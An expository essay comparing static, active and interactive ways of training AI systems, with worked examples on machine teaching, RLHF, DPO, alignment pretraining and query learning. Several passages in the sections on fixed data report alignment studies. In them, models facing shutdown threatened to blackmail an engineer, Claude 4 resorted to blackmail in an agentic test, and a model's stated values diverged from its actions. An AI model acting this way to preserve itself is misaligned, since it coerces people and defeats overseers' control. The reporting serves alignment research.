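# Interactive Training of AI Systems by Human Supervisors

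## Who chooses the training data: four ways to teach a machine

Machine learning means building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. To build a spam filter, for example, a developer collects messages, labels each one as spam or not, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Developers usually choose the data before training starts and don't change it afterward. In interactive training, a person watches the system while it learns, tries it on new cases, corrects it, and chooses what to teach it next based on what it did. That person is called the supervisor, and the system is called the learner.

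Interactive training is closer to how people teach each other, but it is much less common. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that most research of the past two decades has gone into powerful learning algorithms for abundant data rather than into making the people who teach machines more effective. Whether that was the right priority depends a good deal on who does what during training.

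### The four arrangements

In static supervised training, people label a set of examples and the developer then trains the learner on the finished set. Researchers used one such set, ImageNet, to train image classifiers. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023), it held roughly 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories, and the labelling took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years. The mistakes that classifiers later made had no effect on the annotators' work.

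Self-supervised learning needs no human labels. The algorithm hides part of the raw data, such as the next word of a text, and trains the learner to predict it, so the correct answers come from the data itself. Developers of large language models start with this method. A person still decides which texts to include but does not judge individual sentences. "Static training" in the broad sense covers both supervised and self-supervised learning, since the data are complete before training starts.

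In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should label. A common method is uncertainty sampling, in which the algorithm searches a pool of unlabelled examples for the one on which the learner's prediction is least certain, requests its label, retrains the learner, and repeats. The person, called an "oracle" in the literature, only supplies labels. Natarajan and colleagues object that this assumes people like being efficient labelling machines.

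*ICE* (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014), a paper about a Microsoft system for building web page classifiers, distinguishes active from interactive learning. In active learning the teacher may only label examples that the machine selects, while in interactive learning the teacher can also supply other information along the way, such as which examples to use or which features of a page should matter. This freedom helps a lot when the thing to learn is rare. If one web page in 10,000 is a book review and the learner needs about 1,000 book reviews, a teacher labelling random pages would have to label around ten million. A teacher who can search can find some book reviews to start from by typing a query. The system also displays the current model's guess for each page, so the teacher can correct only the wrong ones. If the model keeps mistaking magazine reviews for book reviews, the teacher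 may decide that magazine reviews should count and change the definition partway through.

| | Who picks the examples | Do the data depend on the current learner? | What the person may say | Does the person see what the learner does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static supervised training | The developer, before training | No | Labels or demonstrations | Only after training |
| Self-supervised learning | The developer, who selects the raw data | No | Nothing about single examples | Only after training |
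| Active learning | The learner | Yes | Answers to the learner's questions | Only its questions |
| Interactive training | The supervisor | Yes | Labels, corrections, demonstrations, approval, rankings, useful features, and questions of their own | Yes, throughout |

Working systems often fit more than one row of the table. ICE lets the teacher search, but it also selects pages itself, because a teacher building a recipe classifier may forget whole kinds of recipe. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of software that outlines objects in images with a person's help, describes a similar mixture: the system proposes a view, and the person decides where to mark it. The review recommends stating who makes each choice, which is more informative than labeling a whole application "active learning" or "teaching". That seems right, and the table is best read as a list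 of choices that a designer can combine.

### Learning a cut-off

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem to compare how many labelled examples a learner needs under three ways of choosing them. The learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1. Every number below the cut-off is labelled "no", and every number at or above it is labelled "yes". The true cut-off is 0.3725, and the learner's estimate has to be within 0.001 of it.

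Self-supervised learning can't find the cut-off here, because numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 look the same wherever the cut-off lies. Somebody has to provide labels.

When the labelled numbers are chosen at random, the learner can infer only that the cut-off lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". With *n* labels, neighbouring numbers are about 1/*n* apart, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. Being confident of the result takes more, because after 1,000 random draws there is still about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none has landed in the thousandth just below the cut-off. For 95% confidence that there is a labelled number within 0.001 of the cut-off on both sides, the learner needs roughly 3,700 labels.

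An active learner can do far better by halving the interval with each question. It requests the label of 0.5 and gets "yes", so the cut-off is no higher than 0.5. It then tries 0.25 (no), 0.375 (yes) and 0.3125 (no). After ten questions, the cut-off lies between about 0.3721 and 0.3730, a gap narrower than 0.001. The error after *n* questions is on the order of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

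A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples. She shows the learner that 0.372 is a "no" and 0.373 is a "yes", and any learner that fits its examples must then put the cut-off between them. To get within a millionth, random sampling would take about a million labels and halving would take 20 questions, but the teacher would still need only two examples, placed closer together. *Machine teaching* is the study of how a teacher who knows the goal should choose examples for a learner, and the smallest number of examples that is enough is called the *teaching dimension* of the problem. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) had already used the cut-off example, and explained that a teacher needs fewer examples because she can guide the learner to the boundary, which an active learner has to explore for itself.

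The saving persists in harder problems. Zhu and colleagues show that two examples are also enough to teach a support vector machine a flat boundary in a space with any number of dimensions. This algorithm places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, so the teacher only has to pick two points for which the correct boundary crosses the line between them at its midpoint and at a right angle.

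Zhu and colleagues argue that people who already know the answer may still need to train a machine to find it, because knowing something is different from being able to transfer it. A geologist knows how to distinguish kinds of rock, but to teach a student the distinction, she has to show well-chosen rocks. They also describe a person who knows exactly what information she wants to extract from web documents but could not write a rule that a machine could follow.

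The web-document case is the more typical one, and to my mind it takes some of the shine off the number two.

Someone who can label every case correctly may still not know where the boundary is, so she would have to find 0.372 and 0.373 by judging trial cases herself. The number of examples doesn't include this work. All three counts also assume that every label is correct.

### Why the supervisor also has to ask

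The teacher's two examples work only if she knows how the learner turns examples into a rule. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has to find the slope of a line whose true slope is 1. The learner uses ridge regression, a method that pulls its estimates towards zero with a strength that the designer sets. The teacher believes the strength is 1, so she compensates with an exaggerated example, giving *y* = 2 at *x* = 1, where the true line has *y* = 1. This would teach the correct slope if she were right, but if the strength is really 2, the learner ends up with a slope of 2/3.

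The cut-off learner can fail in a worse way. Suppose its software rounds every input to one decimal place and the teacher doesn't know. She gives her two ideal lessons, 0.372 labelled "no" and 0.373 labelled "yes", and the learner receives both as 0.4. No rule fits both lessons, and a thousand more from the same neighbourhood would only add contradictions. Because the learner can't distinguish inputs between 0.35 and 0.45, the closest it can get to the true cut-off is 0.35. That error of 0.0225 is more than twenty times the tolerance.

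Active learning would not reveal the flaw either. A halving learner with this flaw would request labels for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, receive three correct answers, and stop with a cut-off at 0.35. The person who gave the answers would have no reason to suspect the flaw.

The teacher finds out by asking the learner for predictions. She tries 0.36 and 0.44 and gets the same answer for both, although the cut-off lies between them. After more lessons, the two answers still match. The learner's answers change only at 0.35 or 0.45, which suggests that the input is being rounded. She needs to fix the input, because no choice of examples can correct the rounding.

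Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, calls this kind of failure feature-blindness, meaning that the learner has no access to a property that would tell two cases apart. Meek explains that software cannot diagnose this alone, because when two cases that look alike to the learner carry different labels, the data fit two explanations: either one of the labels is wrong or the learner lacks a feature. Meek proposes a program that can find the smallest set of examples containing an error and show it to the teacher. The teacher, who knows what the labels should be, must then decide which explanation is correct.

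In active learning, the machine queries a person for labels; in interactive training, the person also queries the machine for predictions. Zhu and colleagues call this probing and suggest alternating it with lessons, so that each prediction improves the teacher's estimate of the learner's hidden settings.

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) turns probing into an algorithm. The teacher is a program that represents the examples differently from the learner and cannot inspect the learner's internal numbers. It therefore sets "exams", sending the learner a few examples and getting back only predictions. From these it builds a "virtual learner", an estimate of the real one in the teacher's own representation, and uses it to choose the next lesson. How well this works depends on how much information each answer contains. The learners in the study are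 linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add the results. If such a learner returns a graded score, the teacher can reconstruct its state exactly with as many questions as the teacher's representation has dimensions. If it returns only "yes" or "no", the teacher can only approximate that state, using a form of active learning in which the teacher chooses the questions.

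They prove that, under suitable conditions, a teacher that sets exams gets the learner to the goal faster than one that picks examples at random. One condition is that inputs which differ for the teacher also differ for the learner. Rounding violates this condition because it can make different inputs identical to the learner. Exams could reveal the rounding, but the proof doesn't show how to adjust the teaching for it.

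### What counts as interactive

Developers who use static training also ask for predictions when they test the finished model, and if the results are poor they may change the data and train again. According to *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), interactive training differs in the size and speed of this cycle. The paper describes machine-learning practitioners who grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small, and the practitioners went away to adjust the parameters and compute a new grouping for the next meeting. The process was so laborious that the practitioners later wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

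Amershi and colleagues draw on such cases for a criterion of interactive machine learning. Updates to the model are *rapid* (the model changes immediately in response to what the person does), *focused* (only a particular aspect of the model changes) and *incremental* (each change is small, so no single input transforms the model). A person can then see what her last input did and adjust the next one, as users of the early image-marking program Crayons did with brushstrokes. This lets people without technical training steer a learner by trial and error. Large neural networks do not easily meet the requirement for focused updates, since one update usually shifts a great many of the network's internal numbers at once, including some that matter for other tasks.

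Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, define the subject by the relation between the two parties instead. They write about robots and set four minimal conditions:

1. At least one robot interacts with at least one human.
2. The robot learns through the interaction, so that its performance on a task rises over time.
3. The human acts or communicates in ways that influence the robot's behaviour.
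4. The robot acts or communicates in ways that influence the human's input.

Static training fails the fourth condition because the labels would have been the same whatever the learner did. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses a program for reading people's moods. Using the program in conversation does not qualify, but training it during the conversation, on people's responses to what the robot does, would. The list deserves some caution because its second condition requires the teaching to succeed, which excludes a robot that got worse under its user's teaching. The list also does not separate interactive training from active learning. One of the paper's own examples is a kitchen robot that asks for a demonstration when it meets an unfamiliar tool, so the learner is choosing the question. The definition by Simard and colleagues is a better guide to that distinction.

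Baraka and colleagues also sort the information a teacher can give a robot into four main types. A demonstration shows the task, so the teacher must be able to perform it. A correction suggests how to fix a specific error, and the teacher sometimes gives it by taking hold of the robot while it moves. Evaluation, or evaluative feedback, is approval or disapproval of what the learner has just done. It is easy to give, but it often doesn't show what the learner should have done instead. A ranking compares several attempts from better to worse. It suits cases where nobody can specify the best behaviour, but it doesn't measure absolute quality. For example, one walking pattern of an exoskeleton may rank above another even though both are uncomfortable.

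The names of these fields vary by author. Zhu uses "interactive machine learning" to mean learning in which the learner chooses its own data, so the term includes active learning. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) uses its title phrase to mean that engineers or AI agents adjust settings such as the learning rate during a training run.

### Where RLHF belongs

Rankings are the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a method that AI companies use to turn language models into assistants. In outline it has three steps:

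1. The model produces two or more outputs for the same request, and people judge which is better. Each judgement between two outputs is a preference comparison.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. It can then score outputs that no person has looked at.
3. Developers train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. What changes in this step is the model's policy, the rule by which it chooses its answers.

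Developers can then collect new comparisons on the outputs of the improved model and go through the steps again.

Suppose the learner in the cut-off problem makes two guesses, 0.3 and 0.5, and a person says that 0.3 is closer to the truth. The cut-off must then lie below 0.4, the midpoint. A single label for 0.4 would give the same information. If the next pair of guesses comes from the improved learner, say 0.35 and 0.39, the answer narrows the range further. Comparing two early guesses, such as 0.1 and 0.9, would add nothing, because the first answer already placed the cut-off below 0.5, their midpoint. This is one reason to prefer on-policy data, which is data produced by the version of the system currently in training.

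RLHF therefore falls between static and interactive training. People judge the model's own outputs, so the data depend on the learner, unlike a collection such as ImageNet. But people give these judgments in rounds. Within a round, the reward model replaces them, and the policy's outputs can become very different from the ones they judged before anyone looks again. The person who makes the comparisons typically does not choose the requests, cannot ask a follow-up question about a suspicious answer, and does not see how her judgment changed the model. The updates are also not rapid by the criterion of Amershi and colleagues. More frequent rounds, and more freedom for the people in them, would bring RLHF closer to interactive training. Collecting comparisons once and then training to the end against the same reward model is close to using a fixed dataset.

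## The case for training on fixed data

Supporters of static training would rather spend their budget on data and computers than on a person who watches the learner. Their oldest argument comes from the history of AI research.

### Computation instead of human guidance

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a general rule from 70 years of that history: methods that can use ever more computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods built on human knowledge. He attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never improve. This is sensible within a single project, because with fixed computation, adding human expertise is one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation soon becomes available, and the methods that can use it then perform better.

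Chess is one of Sutton's examples. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

If the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, but no more of a supervisor's time. Training that needs a person at every step can therefore grow only as fast as the supply of people.

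Still, the essay supports static training less directly than this suggests. A chess program searches during play, and the strongest Go programs learned from games against themselves, so neither depended on a fixed set of human data. Sutton's rule counts against relying on people, but it doesn't address whether the data should be complete before training starts. Chess and Go also have rules that determine who won, whereas no rule determines what people approve of, so somebody has to supply the answers, as with the cut-off between 0 and 1.

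### What text already contains

Supporters of fixed data reply that people have been writing those answers down for centuries. Suppose a story describes a man who steals from a sick friend, and a model has to predict the letter that the friend's sister sends him. The model will predict it better if it knows that people condemn this kind of theft. Novels, court judgments, advice columns and quarrels on web forums contain a huge number of such cases. A model trained only to predict text should therefore learn a good deal about values without a teacher.

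Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, used the success of language models to challenge an older fear that people would be unable to write down everything they care about for a machine. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned about advanced AI, had illustrated this fear with a genie. You wish for your mother to be far away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it, because the wish left out most of what you care about, such as her health.

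Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers always expected a very advanced AI to understand human values. But such an AI might still be no help, since it could lie about those values or stay silent. On his reading, MIRI wanted an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is, and expected this to be hard to build because human values are complicated. Barnett argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already close to such a function, though he does not claim that it cared about human values. Anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a moral judgement nearly as good as an average person's. It also generally did what users meant, even when they literally said something else. He concludes that MIRI's researchers should now think it easier to make AI systems do what people intend.

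Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting values into a system's preferences rather than its predictions, and that complex values are harder to transfer than simple ones.

Another participant reduced Barnett's answer to one line of code that asks GPT what is good. If an instruction that short can point to human values, they are no longer such a complicated target. A critic objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

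The central question is what evidence would show that a system prefers something and doesn't merely predict it. One commenter asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 was only predicting. Vojta Kovarik posed a more testable question. He wrote that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the open question is whether powerful models will do so robustly, in new situations and under much stronger pressure to achieve a goal.

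Later experiments have given Yudkowsky's distinction some support. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a fictional test in which an AI model reads a company's emails, learns that the company will shut it down, and finds evidence that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In their written reasoning, these models often noted that the threat could count as blackmail, but then put their assigned goal first, so their knowledge about values didn't determine what they did. Barnett's narrower point still holds, since the same models would presumably have given a sensible answer if asked whether blackmail is wrong.

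### Learning preferences from a file

Developers therefore need a way to make a model act on its knowledge, and they can do this with a fixed file too. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on a file of comparisons, without RLHF's separate reward model or freshly produced answers. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shift towards such methods to the heavy computation that reinforcement learning requires.

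Each entry in the file holds a request *x*, the answer *w* that a person preferred, and the answer *l* that the person rejected. Training adjusts the policy to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*w*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*w*|*x*) ) − log( π(*l*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*l*|*x*) ) ] )

- π(*w*|*x*) is the probability that the current policy gives the preferred answer to the request, and π(*l*|*x*) is the same for the rejected answer.
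- π<sub>ref</sub> stands for the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
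- The logarithms are natural ones, and the minus sign makes the loss small when that probability is close to 1.

The formula comes from the goal of RLHF, which is to find a policy that earns a high reward *r* without moving far from the reference model. The best such policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer *y* by e<sup>*r*/β</sup> and then divides by a number *Z* that makes the probabilities for that request add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, a person prefers *w* to *l* with probability σ(*r<sub>w</sub>* − *r<sub>l</sub>*). Both answers belong to the same request, so *Z* cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the expression inside the loss, which uses the policy itself as the reward model.

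In an example comparison with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.03 and the rejected one 0.02. The fractions are now 1.5 and 0.5, their logarithms are 0.405 and −0.693, and the difference is 1.099. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.110, σ(0.110) is 0.527, and the loss has fallen to 0.640.

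The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can stay the same even when both become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer's probability had dropped to 0.01 and the rejected one's to 0.0067. The fractions would be 0.5 and about 0.167, the first again three times the second, so the loss would again be 0.640. But more than four percentage points of probability would have moved to answers outside the comparison, and the file may contain no judgements about those answers.

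DPO also treats every label as correct. Yeh and colleagues examined part of a widely used dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one entry, a user who likes the idea of board games for a date asks for other activities. The reply labeled as preferred only offers more board games, while the rejected reply suggests dancing, hiking and cooking. If the label in the worked example were reversed in this way, the improved policy would have a loss of 0.750, and training would undo the improvement.

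Other problems were bigger than such slips. When Yeh and colleagues' annotators disagreed about an entry, the most common reasons were different thresholds for what counts as a fault (37%), different criteria (29%) and the subjectivity of the question (28%). In other entries both answers were harmful, but the people who made the file could not reject both, so DPO would teach the model to favour one harmful answer over the other.

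### Teaching values through documents

A comparison shows only which answer someone preferred, while a document can explain why. Several groups have recently tried to influence how models act by adding documents about values to their training text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea from pretraining, the self-supervised first stage of training. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most material about AI filtered out. The last two were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's, they considered behaving badly but decided against it. Each test question then gave the model a choice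 between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would bring it some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown.

| Training text | Harmful choices, situations like those in the added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

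The last column matters most, because the researchers wrote no documents to match those questions. All four models then went through the same further training, first on about two million conversations and then with DPO on a file of comparisons. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model, but it averaged four percentage points lower on seven tests of general ability. The two-option questions only measure what a model picks from a list, and a model that picks well might still act badly during a long task.

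Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further and put the values into the ordinary pretraining text. They inserted a short comment into about 10% of the documents, written in the first person by another AI model, that judged the passage by a list of principles. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining, others on the same comments only near the end, and comparison models on none. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the larger model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. For a smaller model trained on less text, the gap was only about 4 points. But late comments were enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

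Tice and colleagues found less reason to start early. When they added their documents only in the last tenth of training or later, they got most of the benefit with a tenth of the material. The best time to start remains unsettled, because the two studies used different documents and different tests, and neither group repeated its main training runs to see how much results vary by chance.

Anthropic already trains its commercial models in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that explaining the reasons should make good values more likely to take hold. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on artificial documents about this constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although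 the stories were not about blackmail. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers, and did slightly better on open-ended questions about Claude's values.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports a larger advantage for documents. A small model trained on about 3,000 documents that linked compassion for animals with good results scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, while one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. But the first model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the format may explain only part of the difference. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

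How long such lessons last seems to depend on later training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit survived reinforcement learning, but they had chosen exercises that also rewarded harmless behaviour. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a less favourable sequence. They trained a model on documents about AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages under a charter designed to be fair, which ignores cost. Then they gave it 8,192 practice cases in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest. When later cases forced a choice between the two, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the practice cases (2%) altered so that the right answer was the cheapest crew instead of the charter's, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

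The two versions were hardly distinguishable in conversation. Both could explain the charter, and they said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. This controlled test shows a gap between knowing the rules and acting on them, which should worry anyone who checks a model's values by asking about them. The result comes from a single invented task, and the 164 were the only practice cases that gave the model a reason to favour either motive. Even so, large training files could easily contain a few examples that reward the wrong thing.

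### Mistakes that are not in the file

Developers finish a fixed dataset before the model that will learn from it exists, so the dataset can't contain that model's own mistakes. Anthropic had a version of this problem with Claude 4, which resorted to blackmail in a test where it worked on its own with access to email. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. That had been enough when people mostly chatted with models. The training included RLHF, so its data weren't strictly fixed, but the range of situations it covered was.

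Describing a rule may not be enough to fill such a gap. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the practice cases but kept them in the documents. Their largest model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never trained on text about the charter. The gain was smaller when the documents described the clauses without worked examples.

Supporters of static training answer that broad enough data will make unforeseen mistakes rare. Minder and colleagues point out that pretraining covers far more kinds of situations than any later stage, so values learned there have more chances to carry over to new situations. On this view, the training data doesn't need to contain a particular mistake if it contains enough related cases and the reasons behind them.

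Kutasov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations closely resembling their tests, but harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%. The researchers then matched that result with 3 million tokens of quite different examples, in which the AI advises a user facing a moral dilemma. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples resembling the tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not seen those examples and whose rate of harmful behaviour on the tests was 0%. Anthropic did discover the original problem by testing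 a trained model, though, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

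## The case for a learner that asks questions

Supporters of active learning want the learner to help find the cases its training data lack. A person who labels messages for a spam filter can't tell which ones the filter already gets right, so she may spend most of her day on easy cases. The filter can compute its confidence for every message and show her those with low confidence.

Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, explain that a learner that asks questions should need fewer labels because it requests only data that might change its current hypothesis. This saves the most effort when raw data are plentiful and labelling them requires an expert. The same reasoning applies to measurements. A robot mapping air pollution can take its next reading where its map is least certain, after accounting for the energy needed to get there.

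### Choosing a question from a pool

In pool-based active learning, the learner picks its questions from a finite collection of unlabelled cases:

1. A person labels a few cases, and the developer trains a first version of the learner on them.
2. For every case left in the pool, the learner computes a probability for each possible label.
3. A selection rule turns these probabilities into a score for each case.
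4. The person labels the case with the highest score.
5. The developer retrains the learner with the new label and goes back to step 2, until the money for labels runs out or no remaining case seems worth a question.

Most of the difficulty lies in step 3. Uncertainty sampling, the common rule from the first section, can use the entropy of the predicted label as its score:

H(*y*|*x*) = −Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y*|*x*) log<sub>2</sub> P(*y*|*x*)

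Here *x* is the case, *y* runs over the possible labels, and the result is in bits. With two labels, the entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the learner is certain.

Expected information gain measures something slightly different, namely how much an answer should narrow down the learner's theories about the task. If *h* stands for a theory and P(*h*) for the probability that the learner gives it, the score is

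gain(*x*) = H(*y*|*x*) − Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P(*h*) H(*y*|*x*,*h*)

The subtracted term is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the learner knew which theory was true. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the theories.

Suppose a filter decides which messages should make a phone ring. Two theories are equally likely so far. Either the owner wants to hear about anything from her manager, or she wants to hear about anything to do with the budget. The filter can ask her about one of two messages. One is a greeting from an old school friend, and whether she wants to hear about it depends on her mood, whichever theory is true. The other is from her manager, about the office party.

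| | Friend's greeting | Manager's message about the party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if the manager theory is true | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of "yes" if the budget theory is true | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of "yes" overall | 50% | 60% |
| Entropy of the answer | 1 bit | 0.971 bits |
| Average entropy once the theory is known | 1 bit | 0.675 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.296 bits |

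Uncertainty sampling picks the friend's greeting because its answer is the hardest to predict, but the filter learns nothing from that answer about which of its two theories is right. Expected information gain picks the manager's message. A "yes" would raise the probability of the manager theory from 50% to 75%, and a "no" would lower it to 12.5%.

The two rules agree whenever each theory predicts a definite answer, because the subtracted term is then zero. This was true in the cut-off problem, where every question halved the interval and provided one bit of information. Realistic learners have too many theories to sum over, so developers often keep a small "committee" of theories and choose the case that splits it most evenly. The choice depends heavily on the model that makes it, so the labels may be less useful for training a different model later.

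### Angluin's two kinds of question

A learner that can only request labels is quite limited in what it can find out. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compared several richer kinds of question, two of which became standard. In a *membership query*, the learner presents one case and asks whether it belongs to the concept. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents its whole hypothesis and asks whether it is right. If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher must also supply a counterexample, a case on which the hypothesis and the concept disagree.

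Angluin illustrates both with poker. The concept to learn is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can reject this with the same two hands, because the rule predicts a win for the twos. She could also answer with two hands that contain no pairs, the first with a queen as its highest card and the second with a jack. The first hand wins, but the rule predicts that it doesn't.

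A single equivalence query can replace thousands of membership queries. Suppose a learner has to find the one code out of 10,000 that opens a combination lock. With membership queries, it tries one code at a time and may need 9,999 tries. If it instead uses an equivalence query to propose the hypothesis "no code opens this lock", the teacher must reply with a counterexample, and the only one is the correct code.

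This is an extreme case of a general method that Angluin describes. The learner proposes the set of all cases that more than half of its remaining hypotheses include. Any counterexample is then a case on which the majority was wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the hypotheses. With *N* hypotheses, about log<sub>2</sub> *N* questions are enough, or at most 13 for 10,000. The learner must be allowed to propose any set, however. If it may only propose hypotheses of the form "the code is 4071", equivalence queries are no better than trying the codes one by one.

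Angluin's 1987 algorithm combines the two questions. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present it as a way to identify a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. Membership queries show whether the machine accepts particular strings, and counterexamples reveal distinctions that the learner's version missed. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

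Angluin calls someone who can answer both questions a "minimally adequate teacher", though the job is demanding. To answer an equivalence query, the teacher has to examine the learner's complete rule, compare it with what she knows, and find a place where it fails. So the most powerful question in the theory of learners that ask questions already depends on a teacher who inspects the learner.

Angluin doubts that a human expert could answer such questions reliably and suggests random testing as a substitute. A person labels randomly drawn cases, and the learner checks its hypothesis against them. If the hypothesis is wrong on at least 1% of cases, 299 random cases have at least a 95% chance of revealing an error, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is about 0.05. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would have only about a 3% chance of turning up in the same test.

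To ask a membership query about a certain combination of features in X-rays of possible tumours, a learner would have to produce a convincing artificial X-ray for the expert to classify. Choosing from a pool of real X-rays avoids this problem, but the most informative X-ray may not be in the pool.

### Asking people what they want

When a learner needs to know what a person wants, that person is the only source, and she may never have put it into words. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) starts from the difficulty of writing a reward function, the formula that scores a machine's behaviour, which even experts get wrong. People find it much easier to demonstrate a task or say which of two attempts they prefer, but such data are ambiguous and contain mistakes. Brown therefore wants a system to keep track of the different reward functions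 the person might have in mind, and to ask for more input when it is too unsure how to behave.

The rule for choosing questions is the same for comparisons as for labels. Suppose a robot carries coffee through an office, and it considers it equally likely that its user cares mainly about speed or mainly about a smooth ride. It can show her two rides and ask which she prefers. Under the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, a ride that is better by 2 units of reward wins the comparison with probability σ(2), about 88%.

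If the robot asks the user to choose between a quick, smooth ride and a slow, jerky one, both theories predict an 88% chance that she picks the quick, smooth one, so the expected information gain is zero. If the choice is between a quick, jerky ride and a slow, smooth one, the speed theory predicts an 88% chance that she picks the quick ride and the smoothness theory predicts 12%, so the expected gain is 0.473 bits. The rule also leads the robot to avoid pairs that the user could hardly tell apart, because every theory would predict a chance of about 50% for each ride.

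A well-chosen comparison can inform the user as well. Once the robot has learned that smoothness matters, it can show her two smooth rides that differ only in speed. She can tell from this question that the robot has learned about smoothness but is still unsure about speed.

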